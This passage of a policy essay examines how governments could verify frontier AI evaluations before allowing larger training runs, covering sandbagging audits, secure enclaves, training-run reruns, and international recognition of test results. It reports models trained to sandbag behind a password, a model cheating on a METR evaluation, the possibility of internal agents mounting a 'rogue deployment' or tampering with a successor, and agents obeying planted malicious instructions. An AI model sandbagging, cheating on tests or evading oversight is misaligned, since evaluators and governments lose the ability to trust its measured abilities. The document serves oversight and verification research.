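The best test of this question so far was a game that Taylor, Black and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute with outside partners, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means that a model hides what it can do. One team prepared five versions of an open model, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to confuse the investigators.

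A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and using probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models, so it classified only one of the five models correctly. The probes did better than the other methods, but the odd habits also triggered them. The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and still classified only two correctly.

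After the investigators trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, it always performed at its full ability. Some honest models also improved, so the training didn't reliably identify the sandbaggers. That would matter much less to a certifier at a compute gate, which needs to know the most a model can do, whatever the reason for an earlier low score.

The training only worked when the correct answer came from the same kind of task. For a weapons test, somebody therefore has to write out a dangerous answer, and for a task beyond any human expert, there may be no answer available. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities may be easier to draw out of models with a built-in password than out of a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

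Evidence on reading a model's internals is less encouraging. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and compared the tools it could use. Well-built black-box tools did best overall, though white-box tools helped with some models. The raw internal readouts were too long and noisy for the investigator to use without several stages of filtering. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also discusses how an informative readout may not lead to a successful audit. In its experiments, black-box audits succeeded more often with models that readily put their hidden bias into words (a correlation of 0.79), but a gate also has to deal with models that don't.

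On this evidence, a certifier should get at least a version of the model without safeguards, its raw reasoning and permission to fine-tune it. Access to the model's internal activity is also useful, but evaluators probably can't decide a close case with current tools. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access where a deployment decision depends on the results, and a decision to open a gate matters at least as much.

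### Records, staff and unreleased models

Training data can show which dangerous knowledge a model has had a chance to learn. A developer can let an evaluator check the data without handing it over. In a trial described by EleutherAI, an outside evaluator practised on mock data, then used PySyft, a system for controlled queries, to examine how much harmful material a private training set contained. Access to internal test results can also reveal whether a developer reported only its favourable runs.

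Staff can explain what the documents leave out. Anthropic describes daily contact with British and American government testers during critical phases, with frequent technical sessions. Such contact makes testing faster, but evaluators who depend on the developer's engineers to interpret results may adopt those engineers' assumptions.

Evaluators at a gate also need access to the models that a company is using internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model might tamper with its successor during such a period. If that happened, testing the first model at the gate would come too late to protect its successor.

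For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it.

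Evaluators also need time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. SecureBio had 15 business days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and received the versions being considered for launch only a week before its final report was due.

### Four levels of assurance

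The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* combine access, time and scope. They apply to a whole company, because a sound assessment of one model can still mislead if the company is also running a riskier one.

| Level | Access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Mostly black-box, for a few weeks or months, with some internal documents | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in safeguards | Skills that need expert elicitation, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | Available |
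| AAL-2 (moderate) | Grey-box for months, with full safety cases, samples of training logs, compute records and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 (high) | White-box for years, with all training data and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or the hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
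| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, for several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

In January 2026 the best audits reached AAL-1. The most ambitious audits since then probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR's spring exercise examined companies as well as models, but it was limited to a one-month window and had no grey-box access. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo lasts long enough for AAL-2, but Mowshowitz finds that it does not include employee-level access.

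A gate needs more than that. AAL-3 is the lowest level at which auditors can check the claim that nobody has secretly trained above the limit, and even then a very sceptical party would not rely on the audit where the stakes were very high. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the top level "treaty-grade", meaning that it is intended for agreements such as those between the United States and China. The paper's rough cost estimates run from $300,000 for a short AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Its estimates of when those two levels would be ready assumed large investments starting soon after January 2026.

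### Both sides have something to hide

A developer has good reasons to keep its weights private. They cost an enormous amount to produce, and anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that governments increasingly treat weight security as a national security matter, so a company may restrict access to them even among its own staff.

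Evaluators have to keep their questions out of future training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. A government's tests for weapons skills may also be classified, because the questions reveal what its experts know.

Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers and rely on a promise that nobody will record them. They could keep the questions private by running the model on their own machines, but Trask and colleagues know of no case where a developer released frontier weights to an outsider just to protect a benchmark.

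### Company premises and cleared staff

The simplest way to guard against leaks is to bring the evaluators to the model. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms", where a few people can examine confidential documents but cannot take copies away. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends similar rooms for sensitive AI records, along with monitoring auditors' laptops and letting each auditor see only part of the operation.

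Software can provide much of the same protection. With what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, evaluators can run any analysis or training on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. This is probably the quickest way to give national testers enough access, and it requires no new science.

Testing a model on the developer's own machines protects the developer's secrets much better than the evaluator's. The developer could record the questions or secretly substitute a less dangerous model. Security clearances help with a different problem, by letting a government share classified tests with people it has vetted. But each state clears its own people. An American clearance would not reassure the Chinese government, and neither government would readily let the other's inspectors work inside its leading laboratories.

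### Sealed processors

A secure enclave is a processor, or part of one, that keeps its work secret even from the owner of the machine. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private key for signing messages. Whenever the enclave starts, it also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in its memory, so the owner sees only scrambled data.

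The enclave also produces an attestation, a signed record of the software it has loaded. For each layer of software, it computes a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Outsiders inspect the published source code, build the same software themselves and compare the hashes. If the hashes match, they know what the machine will do with their data before they send any. They still have to trust that the chip maker and the owner of the machine will not conspire against them.

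OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a tiny first trial, carried out in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. The trial used GPT-2, an open model that was already five years old, in place of Anthropic's own model, and the test set had five rows. *Attestable Audits* (2025) then ran three safety benchmarks in an enclave, using a compressed model that scored slightly lower than the uncompressed version.

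In August 2026 Google announced a trial in which the model weights and the test questions were both confidential. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights and Google could see neither the questions nor the answers. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

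Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection was incomplete. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to go ahead without a full inspection of it. Google also signed and verified the attestation. A machine's owner is usually assumed to have little reason to help one user cheat another, but Google owned the model as well as the machine. The enclave kept the questions secret, but the testers had only black-box access to the model. In principle, an enclave could also run fine-tuning or white-box tools.

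### A data centre that both sides have inspected

Enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves using a device that cost less than $1,000 and sat between the processor and its memory. An attacker with such keys can forge attestations. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a guarded cloud data centre, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty that leaves the machine with the party suspected of cheating.

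*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small "trusted clusters" that both sides can physically secure. Each side would inspect the equipment before it went in, neither could enter alone, and both would control the cable that carries results out. Evaluators could then use white-box methods without being able to take the weights with them.

Inspecting the chips would be hard. The leading designs come from American companies, and a Chinese inspector would want proof that they contain no hidden functions. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes destructive testing of sample hardware at its top level. Suppose inspectors take apart 50 servers chosen at random from 1,000. If 50 had been tampered with, the inspectors would have a 93% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one had been tampered with, the chance would be 5%, and that one might be enough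 to leak a model.

Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon. The detectors were to sit behind an "information barrier" that showed only a red or a green light. Inspectors had to be able to trust the light without the weapon's owner having to worry that the equipment would leak secrets. The partners demonstrated prototypes but never put them into routine use.

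### A secret test, step by step

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and wants permission to train a larger one. A test in a sealed machine could go as follows.

1. When training ends, the developer computes a hash of the weights and lodges it with the authority. This cryptographic fingerprint is only 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about the model, but the developer cannot later swap in different weights without changing it.
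2. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the tests, and on what it may release, such as a pass or fail for each threat.
3. The sealed machine starts and signs an attestation. Both sides check that it is genuine, that it is new and that the machine has loaded the agreed program.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the tests, each encrypted so that only this machine can read them.
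5. The program computes the fingerprint of the weights and stops if it differs from the one on file.
6. The program runs the tests, releases the signed result and erases everything else.

If the hardware can be trusted, the result proves that this exact file got this score on these tests. Another government could check the signature without seeing the weights or the questions. But the proof covers only that file, and even a tiny amount of further training changes the fingerprint, so every revised model would need a new test unless a rule exempted changes too small to matter.

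The result doesn't show whether the evaluator tried hard enough. A sealed machine could even make elicitation worse, since good testers read transcripts, notice what went wrong and try again. METR examined what GPT-5.6 Sol did to find out how much it had cheated. If a machine had released only a score, that score could have been either 11 hours or 270. In Google's trial, AVERI's staff could read the answers, which is a sensible compromise. But the more text the machine releases, the more a rival could learn about the model or use to train its own.

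By late 2026, most of these steps had worked on a small scale. Fingerprinting a file is routine, and Google's trial covered the attestation, the encrypted transfer and the secret tests. But the trial used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need at least 25 such chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues list sealed clusters of machines as a next step.

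### Was it the model they trained?

The fingerprint also does not establish where the weights came from. A developer could submit a weak model with an accurate fingerprint and keep a stronger one for itself. The authority would need evidence that the submitted weights came from the declared training run and that no other large run took place.

One way to verify a training run is to repeat parts of it. The developer saves the unfinished model at regular intervals, fingerprints each copy and records the data used in between. The verifier then picks some intervals at random, reruns them on a trusted cluster and checks that each rerun produces the model the developer reported. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer faked 100 of them, 20 random checks have an 88% chance of catching at least one. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, those checks would take 1,000 H100s about two months, within the six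 months that *Rolling Thresholds* allows for approval.

The method isn't ready. Large computations rarely repeat exactly, because chips add numbers in varying orders, so the verifier has to accept small differences that a dishonest developer might exploit. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an open research problem. To rule out a second, secret run, the verifier would also have to account for the rest of the developer's chips, perhaps with power meters or devices that intercept traffic between chips, which also need further development.

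After a model passes, the authority would have to confirm that the company is using the version it submitted. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes using statistical signatures to compare the behaviour of the model in use with that of the tested one.

Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers need no new hardware and could start at the first gate. Training a frontier model takes many people, and a company that submitted the wrong model would need everyone who knew to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well such programmes work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

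## Why would one state accept another state's test results?

A national regulator with authority over every training run in its own country may still have no access to laboratories abroad. The British institute tests American models because their developers, and lately the US government, allow it. If several states shared a compute gate, most would have to rely on tests their own staff could not run.

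States could use mutual recognition or joint testing. Under mutual recognition, a state accepts another state's test results or certificates as if they were its own. Under joint testing, evaluators from two or more states test the same model, either together or separately by an agreed method. Mutual recognition is quicker and keeps the model in its home country, but it requires a government to trust a foreign certifier, as other countries' aviation regulators trusted the FAA until the second 737 MAX crash.

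Access to models is also unequal. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so American testers can download them and test them however they like, while Chinese testers can at most use the public interfaces of the leading American models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated what it called misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation's release to warn against relying on foreign AI. The security finding may well be right, but a Chinese official could hardly accept that evaluation as a certificate.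 A shared gate would have to test only for dangers that all the participating governments recognise.

### Allies testing the same models

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. These tests remain the clearest public example of two states testing the same closed model.

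The institutes shared their findings but mostly ran their own tests. On hacking, for example, the American institute gave Claude 40 public challenges, and it solved 32.5% of them. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private, and Claude solved 36% of the apprentice-level ones. These were different tasks, so neither institute had checked the other's result, although the two figures are close.

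Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of institutes in November 2024. Its members tried something closer to a check by running the same tests on the same models. They used models with open weights, so they didn't have to ask developers for access. In the first exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, participants found that small differences in how they set up a test could change the score. The second covered ten languages and showed that automated graders still needed human reviewers to catch their mistakes. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, data leaks and hacking, where settings such as the number of attempts can also greatly affect the results.

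These institutes were friendly, tested the same model and had no financial stake in the outcome, yet they still got different numbers. Different results from two states at a compute gate would therefore be poor evidence that either had cheated. They would also give a government an easy excuse to dismiss a result it disliked, unless the states had agreed on the settings in advance.

Standardizing everything has a drawback, though, because institutes that use identical methods make the same mistakes. If two institutes each miss a dangerous skill 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. If half of each institute's misses instead come from a weakness in their shared method, both miss it about 11% of the time. The best arrangement is probably a common set of tests, so that the institutes can compare results, plus some private tests that each designs for itself.

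### Washington tells its companies to wait

In September 2026, testing between allies ran into the more basic problem of getting access to models. Early that month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get these models either.

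Politico explained why two days later. The White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked both companies not to share new models with the British testers until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites a senior official's explanation that American systems should be secure before partners receive the models, which is a reasonable concern when a model can find unknown software flaws. The official also said, more bluntly, that it was "because they're American companies".

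On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed its request, so developers could again give the British institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story and noted that neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives had immediately responded to a request for comment. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls the change a big win for the UK and expects a fight over the international regulation that Britain wants.

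But the reversal only allows companies to share a model and doesn't require them to, and the White House could make the same request about the next one. For more than two weeks, a close ally with probably the best government testers in the world had to wait for an American review whose methods and passing standard the US had not published. If the two countries had shared a gate with mutual recognition, the British government would have had to accept the American verdict or block the model without having tested it.

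A treaty could reduce this risk by giving partner institutes access on the same day as the home institute and keeping the gate closed until they have all reported. A government that delayed its allies' tests would then delay its own companies too.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to the choice of delegates, who were generalist diplomats and security officials without technical capacity or authority over frontier models.

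The two governments tried again during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, when they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's nearly identical statement, which uses "AI" throughout. The difference in wording is harmless here, but it would matter more if the two sides were defining a dangerous capability.

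Remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, released on 11 November, added testing to the US-China dialogue: the two governments planned to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models and testing them before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Bessent gave no start date for the incident channel. A week before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that he had made no commitment to slow development, and that in September China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow frontier models. So neither government had accepted the halt in development that a compute gate is supposed to end.

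EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The concrete result Bessent announced afterwards was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

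Exchanging testing practices would be useful, but it falls well short of recognizing each other's results. Each government could learn how the other tests whether a model helps with, say, nerve agents, and still reject every result the other reports. An exchange would also need a suitable participant from each country. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where the people who can evaluate models are not the people with power. CAISI is the obvious American participant, but its published assessments of Chinese models make it an awkward choice. China has no evaluator of frontier risks with clear authority.

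Asia Society suggests that biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest area to start with, because neither the US nor China wants third parties to gain those capabilities. Hacking is harder, since each government suspects the other of using it. The US has relevant experience outside CAISI. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. That secrecy limits what they could show a Chinese counterpart.

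### Three ways to check a rival's claim

On 24 November, a few days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and European researchers on how the US and China could verify commitments about frontier AI. It begins with the need to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. "This model is safe" is too vague for a foreign government to verify, but "this file scored below 20% on this test, with these tools and this budget" is much easier. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* similarly proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims and keep weights, training data and test questions hidden.

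Shih and colleagues then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, three approaches they regard as complementary. Proposals by others help show what each could involve.

Oversight relies on people and institutions. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a strong version in which inspectors get read-only access to a laboratory's internal logs and communications, work alongside its staff and question them. This arrangement requires almost no new technology and could reveal whether testers had been careless. It would also show a rival's inspectors nearly everything the laboratory knows about training models, so it seems far more plausible between Britain and the United States than between the United States and China.

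With proof-based verification, a state doesn't have to trust whoever reports a result. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for tests that third parties can replicate and points out that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. It is encouraging that a Chinese security scholar supports this approach, but such a proof can't show that the testers tried hard enough.

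Infrastructure-based verification puts the checks in chips, networks and data centres. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes combining network taps with reruns of some of the work. Each side would supply machines it trusts for the reruns, and the two sides would compare the results. The side that owns the data centre would still have to let the other side's equipment in.

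A gate would need network taps, signed records and human judgment to check, for example, a claim that a model was trained within the limit and showed no dangerous skill in a thorough test. The taps could support the part about training, a signed record could show which file the testers used, and only people could judge whether the test was thorough.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies. That research could be a good area for cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examined whether joint work would spread dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or create openings for harm, and found verification mechanisms and shared protocols suitable for cooperation.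 If engineers from both countries design a sealed test machine together, each government can at least ask its own people whether it works.

### How thirty states share security certificates

Governments already accept each other's security certificates for computer products. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. In 1998 five countries (Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the US) agreed to recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates, and about thirty states now take part.

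The manufacturer writes down its security claims about the product and pays a licensed laboratory to check them. A national certification body supervises the laboratory, reviews its report and issues the certificate. The other member states accept that certificate without repeating the work. A state can also join without issuing certificates of its own, and the UK, one of the founders, switched to this status in 2019.

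Member states check each other's competence. Before a state can issue certificates that the others recognise, experts from other member states follow its certifiers through a real evaluation. They reassess the certifiers about every five years. This is a good way to check that a foreign certifier works carefully, because the experts see how it handles a doubtful result as well as its final report.

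The standard has seven assurance levels, which describe how deeply the evaluator looked rather than how secure the product is. Members originally recognised each other's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general ceiling to level 2, partly because evaluations in different countries were hard to compare. Certificates up to level 4 can still be recognised if the laboratory follows a detailed profile that members wrote together for that type of product. Above the ceiling, each state decides for itself, though a smaller group of European countries has recognised certificates up to level 7 for smart cards and similar devices. A member can also refuse to recognise a certificate on national security grounds.

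After more than a decade of accepting each other's test results for ordinary commercial products, even states that are mostly allies reduced what they would accept automatically. They continued to accept more where they had agreed on the test in detail or where a small group of specialists knew each other's work.

An AI version would license evaluators in each country, have the national institute supervise them and issue certificates, and let foreign institutes observe some evaluations from start to finish. It would also need a ceiling, perhaps along these lines:

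| Evidence | Could a foreign state accept it without repeating the work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the tested weights | Yes | A trusted machine can recompute it |
| Score on an agreed test in a machine that both sides trust | Yes | The signed record identifies the model, the test and the settings |
| The company's security and internal controls | Between close allies | The judgement depends on visits and interviews |
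| The most a model can do in a dangerous field | No | The result depends on the testers' skill and effort |
| The forecast that a larger model will be safe | No | It is a judgement about a risk that every state would bear |

The last two rows contain the evidence that matters most at a compute gate, so mutual recognition could save a lot of routine work but leave the decisive questions unresolved.

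The comparison fails in other ways. A government that doubts a firewall's certificate can buy another firewall, but it can't avoid the effects of a rival's AI model. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the manufacturer's security claims set the scope, whereas a gate's tests need to cover dangers that the developer would prefer to leave out.

Repeated evaluations under one standard can also all miss the same flaw. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab showed how someone with physical access to a widely used family of Infineon security chips could extract their secret keys. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of the Common Criteria.

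China has adopted the text of the standard but has not joined the recognition arrangement. Rivals can evidently use the same method for years without accepting each other's certificates, which is a reason not to expect too much from the planned exchange of testing practices.

### Blind tests and split samples for chemical weapons

The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty that bans these weapons. When its inspectors collect samples that need off-site analysis, the samples go to designated laboratories, chosen from a list of more than twenty. The list has included American, Chinese and Russian laboratories.

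A laboratory earns OPCW designation through blind proficiency tests, which the OPCW holds twice a year for environmental samples such as soil and water. Each participant receives samples that may contain chemicals relevant to the treaty, and has 15 days to identify any that are present and report its evidence. One laboratory prepares the samples and another helps to mark the answers, under the OPCW's supervision. Designation requires at least two A grades and a B in three successive tests, and a laboratory loses it if it stops taking the tests or its grades fall too low. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails the test, so it can't avoid missing chemicals by reporting every one it suspects.

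These tests show competence, but a competent laboratory might still lie for its government. The treaty therefore requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. The inspected state can keep part of each sample, or take a duplicate, and have it analysed independently. The OPCW also sends the laboratories control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, without telling them which is which. A laboratory that wanted to falsify a result would not know which sample was real or what the other laboratory would report.

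The system faced a hard test in 2018, after someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A British government laboratory identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain asked the OPCW to check. An OPCW team collected its own samples and sent them to designated laboratories, which confirmed the identification, so other governments did not have to rely on Britain's word alone.

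Russia did not accept the outcome. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different chemical agent. The OPCW replied that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample, which its own laboratory had added to check the quality of the analysis. Russia had thus used a quality check to attack the finding. It had earlier proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but the OPCW's executive council rejected the proposal by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. Good laboratory practice can persuade undecided states, but it may never persuade the state under suspicion.

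### Could AI institutes take the same tests?

Blind proficiency tests would transfer fairly well to AI. An organiser could take models with open weights, train dangerous-looking but harmless skills into some of them, and make those skills appear only when the prompt includes a password, as the red team did in the British institute's sandbagging game. Institutes would then have a fixed time to find out what each model could do. The investigators in that game flagged models that were not sandbagging, so they would have failed by the OPCW's standards, as perhaps every institute would at present.

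Such a test needs enough models to separate good institutes from lucky ones. Suppose one institute finds 95% of hidden skills and another finds 70%. With only three models, the weaker institute has a 34% chance of finding every hidden skill. If the test uses ten models and allows one miss, the stronger institute passes 91% of the time and the weaker one 15%. Ten models would be a modest expense for a government, especially since one set could test every institute in the world.

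But the organiser can only plant skills it knows about, and only in models much smaller than those at the gate. Chemists have reference data on known compounds, but no comparable catalogue exists for what an AI model might do. An institute would also know it was being tested, so it might put its best people on the proficiency test and make much less effort with its own country's leading model.

A split sample could catch that. Two institutes from different states would test the same frozen model, and a large gap between their results would show that one had missed something or made a mistake. Splitting a sample is easier in AI than in chemistry because copies of a file are identical, while two spoonfuls of soil may differ.

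Sharing a model's weights is riskier than sharing a chemical sample because a copy of the weights is the entire model. A laboratory that receives a trace of nerve agent cannot use it to start production, but an institute that received a frontier model's weights could run the model, study it or pass it to its armed forces. The weights would therefore have to stay in a sealed machine, with each institute sending in its tests. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that AI systems could eventually run evaluations without leaking sensitive data. An AI tester inside the machine could do some of the elicitation that human testers can't do there, if both states had inspected and trusted it.

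The organiser could also use control samples inside the same machine, mixing the real model with others whose abilities it already knew and not telling the institutes which was which until they had reported. An institute that found the planted skill in a control model but no danger in the real one would have shown that it was at least trying. The institutes might still recognise the real model, since a frontier model usually writes noticeably better than a small open one. The controls would therefore have to be models of similar strength, and only the developers have those. The best available substitute might be an earlier model from the same company, with known weaknesses.

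A chemist usually confirms that a substance is present, whereas an evaluator at a gate has to support the claim that a danger is absent. Two laboratories that find the same molecule by different techniques leave little room for doubt. But if an American and a Chinese institute both fail to get weapons help from a model, they may have shared a weak method, or neither may have spent enough on the test. A positive finding would be much easier for another state to accept, because the institute could show it a transcript and it could run the same prompt in the sealed machine.

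Someone would also have to prepare the control models, keep the answers secret and choose which institutes test which developer's model. The OPCW's staff do the equivalent work for chemical samples. The international network of institutes could do it for its members, but China isn't a member, and an American or British organiser would know in advance which models its own institute would receive.

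## How much should an international body do itself?

Blind tests and split samples need an organiser that no participating government controls. An international body could take on that small job and little else. The published plans give it a larger role, ranging from an occasional audit of national regulators to a monopoly on building the most powerful models.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a relatively light role for an International AI Organisation (IAIO), which would certify states rather than models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which national institutes would test models and accept each other's results. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn those institutes into licensing authorities. *Taking control*,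 by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would put a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) above the national regulators. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. MAGIC would also be the only organisation allowed to train models above a fixed ceiling.

| Plan | Who tests | Who reviews | Who signs | What the international body does itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
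| IAIO | Developer or a third party | National regulator | National regulator | Certifies regulators, and checks firms if a state asks |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National institutes | National institutes | Unclear: institutes judge, states enforce | May inspect sites |
| ControlAI | Not specified | National regulator | National regulator | No international body |
| *Taking control*, below the ceiling | Developer, with government inspectors checking | National regulator or MAGIC | National regulator or MAGIC | Sets the risk limit and certifies regulators |
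| *Taking control*, above the ceiling | MAGIC | MAGIC | MAGIC and world leaders | Everything |

### Certifying states

The IAIO's auditors would check whether a country's laws contain the agreed international standards and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues borrow the method from aviation, shipping and banking. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audit how governments oversee airlines and ships. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, also checks whether a state's rules work in practice, using 11 defined outcomes.

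Under one version of the plan, each certified state would license frontier models (for example, those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before a training run, a company would tell its regulator about the data, the training method and the hardware. Data centres could not rent chips to an unlicensed company. A compute gate would fit into this fairly easily. States would agree on a higher limit, the IAIO would write it into the standard, and each national regulator would decide which of its own developers could train up to it.

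Certified states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states and would refuse to sell those states chips, while the IAIO itself could not fine anyone. Aviation has a similar system. The FAA rates foreign aviation authorities against ICAO's standards, and it downgraded Mexico's in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023, regardless of how safe each airline was.

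Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a cheat is expensive, so each state would normally prefer to leave it to the others. Under this rule, a state that kept trading with the cheat would lose its own certificate. The arrangement would be fragile, though, because if one or two large markets left, many others could follow.

The proposal in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies on chip controls alone and would let only countries with a certified regulatory regime import the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that each dual-use good covered by nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

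Such sanctions would work well to stop a developer from moving to a country with lax rules, but they would do much less to restrain the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. If the IAIO decertified the United States, the other members would have to give up American AI products, and the best chips they could withhold are American designs. The sanctions would also be a weak threat to China because, Trager and colleagues expect, certification alone would not lift existing export controls.

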